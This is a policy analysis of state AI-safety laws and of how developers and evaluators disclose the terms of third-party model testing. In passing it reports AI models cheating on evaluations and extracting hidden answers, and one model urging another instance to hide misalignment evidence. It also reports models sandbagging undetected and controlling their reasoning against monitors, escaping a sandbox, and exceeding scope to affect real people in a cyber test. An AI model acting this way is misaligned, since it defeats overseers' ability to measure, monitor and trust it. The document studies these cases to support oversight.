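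Lawmakers dropped the audit in the September amendments. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol. It would also have identified any parts of the protocol too unclear to judge compliance, which would have been useful because developers have reason to keep the protocol vague. The auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General, who would have published only anonymous, aggregated information.

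Illinois has revived the idea in a stronger form with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses California's thresholds and repeats its clause on third-party evaluators word for word. The framework duty, which includes describing how the developer uses third parties (§10(a)(5)), begins on 1 January 2028. The Act gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so that duty appears to begin when the Act takes effect in 2027.

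Illinois also requires the summaries in large developers' transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". If several companies comply, researchers could collect all their statements about outside evaluators and compare them across models, though the comparison would be only as informative as the statements.

The main difference between the Illinois Act and the other states' laws is the audit in §10(d). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Neither party may have a financial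 interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The Act does not specify whether fees for earlier testing would count as a financial interest, which could affect evaluators who want to become auditors.

Unlike an ordinary evaluation, the audit comes with some of its terms fixed by law:

- **Who audited:** The report must list the personnel involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.
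- **Access:** The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The report must describe the methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed.
- **Time:** The Act sets no minimum, and the report does not have to state how long the audit took.
- **Publication:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions".

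The developer therefore has no right to approve the audit report and cannot legally suppress an unfavourable one. It can redact the report for the same reasons as in California, but must describe the redactions. It also has considerable control over how the auditor works, and may require the auditor to read materials on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality requirements. An auditor that thought the redactions excessive might be unable to explain why in public.

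The state may not see much more than the public does. The developer must send the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and the access they can request is also "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to receive some. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, normally receives an unredacted Model Report.

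*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both Illinois's SB 315 and the EU code as examples of third-party evaluation in regulation. The EU code requires outsiders to evaluate the model, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own framework. The Act gives the auditor a right to "materials" but does not mention access to models. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant in a year when no outsider tested any of its models.

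The audit could still improve what the public learns about evaluations. Because it covers transparency reports, an auditor could check a developer's statement about outside evaluators' involvement against the evaluators' contracts and the company's records. If the developer claimed more than the records supported, the auditor would have to report a material deviation. But a vague statement would probably pass, because the auditor can only enforce the duty as written, and on the narrow reading that duty requires little.

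The penalty for failing to have an audit, or for violations that California also punishes, is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. As in California, only the Attorney General can bring a case.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. As introduced, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that reduced the penalties and brought the Act closer to California's law. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new enforcement date.

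New York's amended Act adds almost nothing to SB 53 on outside testing. Developers must summarize the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement in the risk assessment, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As in California, a system card can serve as the report, and developers can redact it for similar reasons if they justify the redactions and keep records. A sentence that satisfies California's clause should therefore also satisfy New York's.

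### What federal law could displace

California's law is the only one of the three in force until January. A federal law could still override all of them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois Act a year later, he complained that Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework even without federal action. If so, the weak clause on evaluators is now close to a national standard too.

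SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The second exception could directly affect outside testing, because the federal testing centre CAISI works under agreements with developers. If such an agreement barred a company from revealing CAISI's involvement, the company could argue that it did not have to include that involvement in its transparency report.

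Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent to the Illinois Act, and a developer that follows it will count as complying with the Act. To qualify, the federal standard must include comparable incident reporting, comparable ways of dealing with catastrophic risk, and independent audits at least as strict. It does not have to include public reporting on evaluators, so a federal standard could qualify and still free developers from the Illinois requirement to publish the sentence on outside involvement. California's equivalent provision covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to publish the transparency report there.

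### Is disclosure worth much without verification?

The main criticism of SB 53 is that nobody checks what developers publish. The committee made this criticism in its July analysis, when the bill still included the audit. It compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and argued that the law's aims would "necessarily require third-party verification". It also quoted the governor's working group, which had pointed out that developers can disclose only what they know and do not fully understand the risks of their own models.

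Without an audit, the Attorney General sees only the system card that the public sees. A false statement would probably come to light only if an employee reported it, a document leaked or an evaluator publicly contradicted it. The good-faith exemption also protects many errors, so the ban on false statements is likely to catch little besides gross falsehoods.

Anthropic defended the bill in a letter that the September analysis reprints. It argued that SB 53 puts the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, without the prescriptive technical mandates of SB 1047. Anthropic and other leading companies already published safety frameworks and system cards, and the law would make this voluntary practice a legal duty. Without that duty, Anthropic argued, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as models became more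 powerful.

This is a good argument for having a minimum standard. A company under commercial pressure can no longer release a frontier model in California without publishing anything about its risks, and employees who work on those risks have some protection if they report a violation. But Anthropic's argument mostly concerns whether companies will keep publishing, and does less to answer the critics' point that what companies publish may be wrong. Lawmakers weakened the "verify" half of the slogan when they dropped the audit.

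For access terms, though, vagueness is a bigger problem than the lack of an audit. An outsider may need months to check the difficult judgement of whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, but an evaluator already knows how many days it had and which version it tested. An evaluator given five days with the public version would immediately notice if a system card reported 15 working days with a helpful-only model, but it could not contradict a card that reported only "external testing".

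Restoring the July clause would therefore make developers' statements easier to check, even without an auditor. It would work best with the other provision lawmakers dropped, which would have let evaluators report violations to the Attorney General despite their contracts. Industry groups would probably object that the details could reveal trade secrets, but developers could still redact those if they explained why. MultiState expects safety advocates to campaign for audits in California and New York. The July clause would cost developers much less than an annual audit, and the public might well learn more about outside testing from it.

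## What developers say in their own system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI routinely name outside evaluators in their system cards, which can also serve as the transparency reports that California's SB 53 requires. But the names are often missing from the front of the card, and readers may have to find the evaluator's own page to learn whether the developer could edit the findings.

### Names inside the card, "external testers" at the front

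In its introduction, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) credits "external testers" with helping to look for gaps in the model's safeguards, without giving their names, their number or the time they spent. But it does report that OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks (attacks that reliably get past the safeguards). Much later in the card, two sections cover UK AISI's work on the model's alignment and on how well overseers can monitor it, and one covers Apollo Research's work on sandbagging.

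OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also has separate sections for UK AISI and Apollo. Apollo's section and the next chapter both start on page 43, so the section is at most a page long. OpenAI writes in its launch post that it ran Astra on "internal and third-party expert evaluations" of hacking ability. This could mean that outsiders tested the model, or that OpenAI ran tests written by outsiders, which would not be an external evaluation.

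Anthropic's summaries don't always name the outside tester. In July, Anthropic credited UK AISI by name for tests of Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, names METR as the outside tester of the model's ability to automate AI research. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, has only one sentence on outside testing of that ability, and it doesn't name the tester: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." The tester was again METR, and the card includes METR's own text, so Anthropic was not trying to conceal the name and probably left it out for brevity.

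| Card or update | Outside testers at the front | Outside testers inside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | UK AISI | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | "External testers" | UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | METR; also "a partner" | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | "Third-party expert evaluations" (launch post) | UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | "External testing" (on AI research) | METR |

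The summary also makes the evidence look stronger than it was. The "determination" is Anthropic's view that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its researchers and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. But METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The evaluation also did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's sentence is still accurate, because findings can be consistent with a conclusion while giving it little support, but someone who reads only the summary cannot tell how much support METR's work provided.

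### METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1

The most informative passage is in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for vetted users who need more help with biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic prints METR's findings over about two pages. METR had "API access with visible reasoning over a period of 10 business days", so it could run the model through Anthropic's programming interface and read its reasoning. That is half the time the EU code gives as an example of adequate access.

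Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research capabilities. One other source, which METR could not disclose, made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers therefore know that this evidence exists and which conclusion it supported, but they cannot judge its quality.

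METR based its assessment primarily on the information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models, and complemented this with three tests of its own. The phrase "external testing" in the card's summary is slightly misleading, because the work was in large part a review of Anthropic's evidence. A review can be just as valuable as a test, but it depends much more on whether the developer's information is complete and correct.

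The limits of METR's own tests help explain this reliance. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. METR could not establish the bound because the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved. It concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported this. Another week with the model would not have helped without harder tasks. As models become too capable for the available tests to measure, the information developers share becomes a more important part of the access terms.

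Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than its predecessors on one of METR's tests, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the models' training for similar tasks, which would make the result weaker evidence of their general research ability. A description of the relevant training data could have helped to settle whether it had.

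### Which version did METR receive?

Even this passage leaves out which snapshot of the model METR tested. According to the card's introduction, results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified, so METR had the finished model if this default covers its test. But Anthropic also writes there that external evaluators test "different iterations", with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The card prints the model's name in square brackets throughout METR's text, which suggests that METR's draft used another label.

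The name "Mythos 5.1" also leaves unclear which safeguards were on. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1. In the section on evaluations, it describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, and separately mentions a helpful-only version that has none. The ambiguity probably matters little for METR's tests, since a model has no obvious reason to refuse an exercise in training a language model, but it could matter a great deal in a biology or cyber evaluation.

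A later summary is clearer about the version. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the summary appeared on 9 November, and notes that another METR report calls the same snapshot "Model 3 Early". So METR tested an early version, which may have differed from the model that customers received.

METR also refers readers to that other report, an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, because it draws on much more internal information. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the fuller assessment put the acceleration at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as three times. A few weeks of API access would hardly have been enough to produce such an estimate. In September, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained twofold acceleration as one reason for placing Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated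 research. It also placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz disagrees with.

### What the card and METR's page each leave out

METR published its account of the Mythos 5.1 test on the same day as the card, and most of the text is identical to the card's section on the test. But METR (2026) opens with a note on independence that is missing from that section. According to the note, METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary. Anthropic then had the opportunity to "review and edit the text", and METR signed off on the final version.

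This arrangement gives Anthropic more than an ordinary review right, because it could change the wording and not just comment on it. METR's sign-off gives METR some protection, since it could presumably have refused to endorse a distorted summary. But readers cannot tell from the note what Anthropic changed, or whether METR could have published its own version if the two had disagreed. The notes for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 have the same wording. The June summary for Mythos 5 does not open with a note.

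A review of an Anthropic risk report, a separate document from the system cards, shows how such a note could be more useful. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review and to redact any part of it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that METR kept all its conclusions and made only minor changes in response to feedback. They also disclose that they worked solely from the internal version of the report. The outright veto probably made these terms worse for METR than those for the system cards, but readers are better informed because the review describes both Anthropic's powers and how it used them.

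The card also describes Anthropic's decision, which METR's page could not be expected to do. Anthropic writes in the introduction that external evaluators' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. Yet when it explains why Mythos 5.1 falls below the threshold for automated research, it rests the conclusion on its staff's experience of using the model and its internal measures of progress, not on METR's work. That work may still have influenced the decision, for instance by reassuring Anthropic that it had missed nothing. Under the EU code, Anthropic has to explain any such influence to the AI Office, but the public gets only the general statement in the introduction.

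The card's section links to METR's home page and to an earlier report, but not to METR's page on this test. Readers would also have to find that page themselves to learn the payment and editing terms.

### SecureBio's account of testing GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the choice of version changed the main result. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants built on the same checkpoint: one with the biological classifiers off, a railfree one, and others with the full safeguards that customers would meet. SecureBio gives the dates as well:

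- **26 October:** SecureBio received access.
- **30 October:** It delivered preliminary findings.
- **6 November:** OpenAI supplied updated versions.
- **13 November:** SecureBio delivered its final report.
- **17 November:** OpenAI released the model.

One test asked the model to help evade DNA synthesis screening, the checks companies use to avoid making dangerous genetic sequences to order. With the classifiers off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. In the versions with full safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request throughout.

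A card that described only the final product could therefore truthfully report 100% refusal without revealing that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared a few weeks earlier. This matters even though the classifiers worked because, as SecureBio points out, attackers may find ways around them and developers may switch them off for trusted users, leaving the model's own refusals as the remaining protection.

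Starting three weeks before the release gave OpenAI time to fix the problem SecureBio found, but it also meant that SecureBio had the updated versions for only six of its 15 weekdays. If a card reported only "three weeks of testing", readers would naturally assume that all of it applied to the released version.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* similarly separates the results for a launch candidate from those for a railfree variant. The model's public name also became ambiguous in August, when OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for this update, distinguishes the two by month. A statement that UK AISI tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" is now unclear unless it does the same. The card's introduction does not mention outside testing, and its table of contents has no heading for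 it. OpenAI may have had a good reason not to commission new tests, since it gave the new version the same risk ratings as the old one.

Access to a model's reasoning is another term whose value depends on the model. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the best models it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Access to the reasoning is still better than no access, but evaluators can no longer treat a chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it as strong evidence that a model is doing its best.

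### Reasons for leaving an evaluator unnamed

Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessor. That finding is almost a year old and does not cover the cards Google has published since. But the omission it describes is more serious than the gaps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's summaries, where a persistent reader can usually find a name further on. A name is useful mainly because it helps readers find other information. For example, anyone who knows that METR tested Mythos 5.1 can find METR's page and learn who paid and who could edit. Without a name, readers cannot look for the evaluator's account or ask the evaluator whether the developer's description is fair.

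SecureBio works on one of the most sensitive subjects in the field, and it announces under its own name that it received a railfree variant, a version of the model with no safeguards. A developer might argue that naming evaluators puts them at risk, particularly if they have such a version, but this would be a good reason only if evaluators normally hid such work. The danger lies mostly in how an evaluator stores and uses the model, and a developer can keep those details private.

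Confidentiality agreements are a weaker excuse for companies, because companies usually draft them and can waive them. A government body, however, may have its own reasons for not revealing which models it has examined, and the developer may be unable to override them. Even then, the developer could disclose that a government agency did the test and asked not to be named.

Evaluators might prefer anonymity if they fear that a developer will use their reputation to endorse a product. Anthropic's handling of METR's findings offers a better solution, because METR could state in its own words that it was not checking compliance with any threshold and that it saw the model as below expert level in research judgement. If a company overstates an anonymous evaluator's findings, the evaluator cannot publicly correct it.

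The best argument for withholding a name probably comes from a recent security incident. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that "a partner" saw the model exploit a vulnerability in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and read files outside. Naming the partner before it had fixed the flaw could have invited attacks. But this reason no longer applies once the flaw is fixed, and a more serious case suggests that evaluators can withstand the publicity.

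On 4 August, UK AISI published a report on an incident during its cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, describes the test conditions. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off, and UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

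Readers need to know both conditions to understand that result. Without knowing about the internet access, they could not tell how an exercise on a simulated network could have harmed anyone outside it. And because the safeguards were off, the rate of nine in 43 does not estimate how often Anthropic's public products would behave this way. The episode also gave UK AISI a reason to stop enabling internet access as standard, and it has since done so.

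### Could a system card include the terms?

In its GPT-6.2 report, SecureBio nearly follows the advice on refusals in OpenAI's May 2026 playbook. It excludes refused answers from its knowledge scores, warns that those scores do not describe the help available to ordinary users, and gives separate refusal rates for different variants. A developer that cites such a score in a system card could repeat the warning in one sentence.

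The minimum-information approach in the Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report may be sensible for security, but it makes disclosing the terms more important. If METR had received only API access for Mythos 5.1, its conclusions would have deserved less weight, and readers would have needed to know that.

Developers can update a system card after publishing it, so they can later add terms that were too sensitive to disclose at launch. OpenAI added new results on automated attacks to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, almost four weeks after publication. That card has a change log, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI could use these logs to add the dates of an outside test, the versions supplied or an evaluator's name as soon as the reason for withholding them has passed.

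## METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol: an evaluator states its own terms

On 26 June 2026 METR published a short report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and opened it with the conditions of the test. METR lists what OpenAI supplied, discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text, and explains how much weight readers should give to a report produced that way. METR doesn't say how long it tested the model. Its main measurement was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

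### What OpenAI supplied

According to METR, OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint of Sol and a railfree version, both through its programming interface;
- Sol with its raw chain of thought;
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product; and
- updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had developed for its Frontier Risk Report.

METR specifies the "final checkpoint", which resolves a question that its text on Claude Mythos 5.1 left open. But it does not specify which results come from that checkpoint and which come from the railfree version.

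The setup guide matters because a model's score depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its commands and returns the results. OpenAI notes in its playbook that a standardised harness may be right for comparing systems but can understate a model's capability if it lacks features that help with the task. METR uses its own standard harness, ReAct, to compare how often Sol and other models cheat. It does not say whether it also ran Sol in Codex, so readers cannot tell whether customers who use Codex would get better results than METR did.

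### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR's main measurement was a time horizon at 50% reliability. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that this does not measure how long the model can keep running. In November 2025, METR had put the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes.

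Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR thinks its prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

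| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

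An invented example shows how much the treatment of cheating matters. Suppose a model honestly solves six of 20 long tasks, honestly fails four and cheats on ten. Its success rate on long tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards the ten attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. In the last two cases the model is still above 50% on the longest tasks, so the evaluator has to extend the curve to lengths at which it has little or no data.

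No way of scoring cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives the model credit for breaking the test. A model probably cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest, so discarding the attempts would make it look too capable. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Cheating had roughly doubled METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4, whereas for Sol the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest.

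All of this depends on METR noticing the cheating, since any cheating attempt it misses counts as a success. The raw chain of thought probably helped. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating in an earlier evaluation. Some of Sol's exploits would also have been visible in its submissions. But an evaluator who saw only whether each task passed could have reported a time horizon of over 270 hours without realising that Sol had cheated.

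### How much of the conclusion came from OpenAI

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, and that it did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because METR did not trust its time-horizon estimates, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The trend is a sensible starting point, but it cannot show whether a particular model departs from it, so much of the evidence about Sol itself came from OpenAI.

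METR's conclusion is also narrower than OpenAI's. In the GPT-5.6 system card, published 13 days later, OpenAI writes that none of the models reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. High is the lower of the two thresholds, so ruling it out is the stronger claim, and METR did not address it. A reader who knows that METR tested Sol's research ability could easily assume METR confirmed OpenAI's rating.

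METR relied on OpenAI even more for its comments on misalignment. It mainly tested capabilities, which it considers the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. But it noted that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and incidents OpenAI shared. The incidents included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

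METR found this partly reassuring. Sol's faults were fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected and reported them, which suggests OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought (which could teach a model to hide its intentions), for extensively monitoring its internal use of models, and for sharing what it found.

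The weak point in this argument is that OpenAI could share only the incidents it had caught. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. A long list of incidents is therefore a good sign about the monitoring, while a short one could mean that the model either behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better. METR accepts that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot determine which, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems, so a few more weeks with the model would not have solved this problem.

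### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR had begun to rely on this kind of information a year earlier, when it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR, the answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and the results of monitoring the model's reasoning were not misleading. Whether such results are misleading depends partly on facts that only the developer knows. For example, if a company had trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, an evaluator could read all of that reasoning and find no sign of them.

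Some of what METR wrote about the checklist never reached the public. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had redacted from the GPT-5 report:

- further details and specific language about the assurance checklist;
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning; and
- some context around an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may well be right, but they made it harder for outsiders to judge how good a reason the checklist gave them to trust the other results. If an answer was hedged, for instance, readers would need its exact wording to know how much it ruled out.

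The list is a good example of disclosure because it describes the type of material removed without revealing any of it. It would have fitted into a footnote of the report, where more people would have seen it. In another comment, Sato agreed that METR should have specified that it tested gpt-5-thinking, and noted that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point.

### The right to approve the report

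The GPT-5.6 Sol report opens with a "note on independence". METR writes that it worked under a "standard NDA" and that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post", because METR had received sensitive information. METR used the same wording for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The word "standard" is not very informative, since the excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements contain both stricter and looser confidentiality terms.

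A footnote to the Sol report separates what METR expected OpenAI to do from what the contract allowed:

- **Informal understanding:** OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not be approving conclusions about safety or risk.
- **Legal right:** OpenAI could block METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.
- **What happened:** METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other change it considered problematic.

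METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on public information. But its main conclusion rested partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so OpenAI had the legal right to block that conclusion unless the scores were already public.

Under terms like these, the more a developer tells an evaluator, the more of the evaluator's conclusions the developer can block. An evaluator that uses only the public product can publish freely, but in this case it might have had little to publish besides three unreliable estimates. The problem will probably grow. Five months after the Sol report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If this makes evaluators rely more on what developers tell them, approval rights will cover more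 of their findings.

METR defends the arrangement. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details without evaluators passing them on, and that developers' checking reports for accidental leaks is very reasonable. It also supports trying out such evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. OpenAI might well have shared less under stricter terms, which would have made METR's report worse.

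But a company can prevent leaks without the right to block an evaluator's conclusions. It could redact specific confidential facts, while the evaluator kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic agreed to roughly this for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but readers know how much they are missing. OpenAI's communications team also had to approve the Sol report, which is odd if the aim was only to protect confidential information, because a communications team looks after a company's public image. But the team may only have been coordinating the timing.

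METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on. OpenAI approved a post containing this warning, which is some evidence that it kept to the informal understanding, but weak evidence of what it would do with a report that a model was too dangerous to release.

### What blocked reports would do to the public record

The following figures are invented. Suppose that evaluators carry out 100 evaluations under contracts that give developers an approval right. Twenty reach unfavourable conclusions, and the developers block 15 of those reports. The public sees the other 85, of which five are unfavourable:

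5 / 85 ≈ 6%

The true share is 20%. Every published report may be accurate, and the evaluators may have changed nothing to please anyone. Readers are misled only when they treat the published reports as a fair sample of all evaluations.

They also cannot correct the error unless they know how often developers block reports. If *u* is the true share of unfavourable evaluations and *b* is the share of those that developers block, the share of unfavourable reports among the published ones is:

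*s* = *u*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ub*)

The same published share of 6% is compatible with very different true shares:

| Share of unfavourable reports that developers block | True share of unfavourable evaluations |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 38% |

It would also help readers a great deal to know how many evaluations ended without a published report. If 15 of the 100 had, readers could work out that the true share was between 5% and 20%. Nobody would have to reveal which models those 15 evaluations covered.

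The real rate of blocking may be far lower than in the example. Anthropic had the right to veto the risk report review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not veto or redact it. However, readers cannot tell from published reports how often developers refuse, because a developer approved every report published under an approval right. An approval right can also affect a report without a refusal, if the evaluator softens its draft to avoid one.

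Evaluators could help disclose terms by labeling their reports, as METR does. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluation reports and labels 12 of them "Partnership". The other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, are labeled "No company involvement". These labels are useful, but "Partnership" covers both the Sol report, which OpenAI had to approve, and the Claude Opus 5.5 summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. The list also includes only public reports. METR could add a label for approval rights and a yearly count of evaluations that ended without a report, although some contracts might not allow the count.

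### What the Sol report leaves out

The most obvious gap is the length of the test. METR gives neither dates nor a number of days, although it did for several earlier OpenAI models. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the public figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its evaluation of GPT-5 took three weeks, from receiving the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 to sharing preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Even those three weeks were shorter than the 20 business days in the EU code.

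Even a stated length can be ambiguous. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, miclchen found that the system card gave 15 days and METR's report gave three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days. Otherwise, they differ by almost a week.

Knowing how long the evaluation of Sol lasted could change how readers understand the main result. METR believes that prompts and task wording influence cheating, so with enough time it could have rewritten some tasks and run them again. Readers cannot tell whether it ran out of time, tried this without success or decided it was not worth the effort. METR writes only that it "initiated" the time-horizon evaluation, which leaves open whether it completed every planned run. Its summary for Claude Mythos 5, published 17 days earlier, also omits the length, but does acknowledge that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations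 and more information from the developer.

By September METR was again stating how long its testing lasted. It reports in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 that it tested the model on five tasks over 10 business days, under an unpaid agreement. The Sol report does not mention payment. METR says it accepts no compensation for any of this work, but that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering.

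| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the test | Three weeks | Not stated | 10 business days |
| Developer's power over the text | Review and approval | Review and approval | Review and editing, then METR's sign-off |
| Effect on the text | Redactions, but no effect on conclusions or tone | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone | Not stated in the note on independence |
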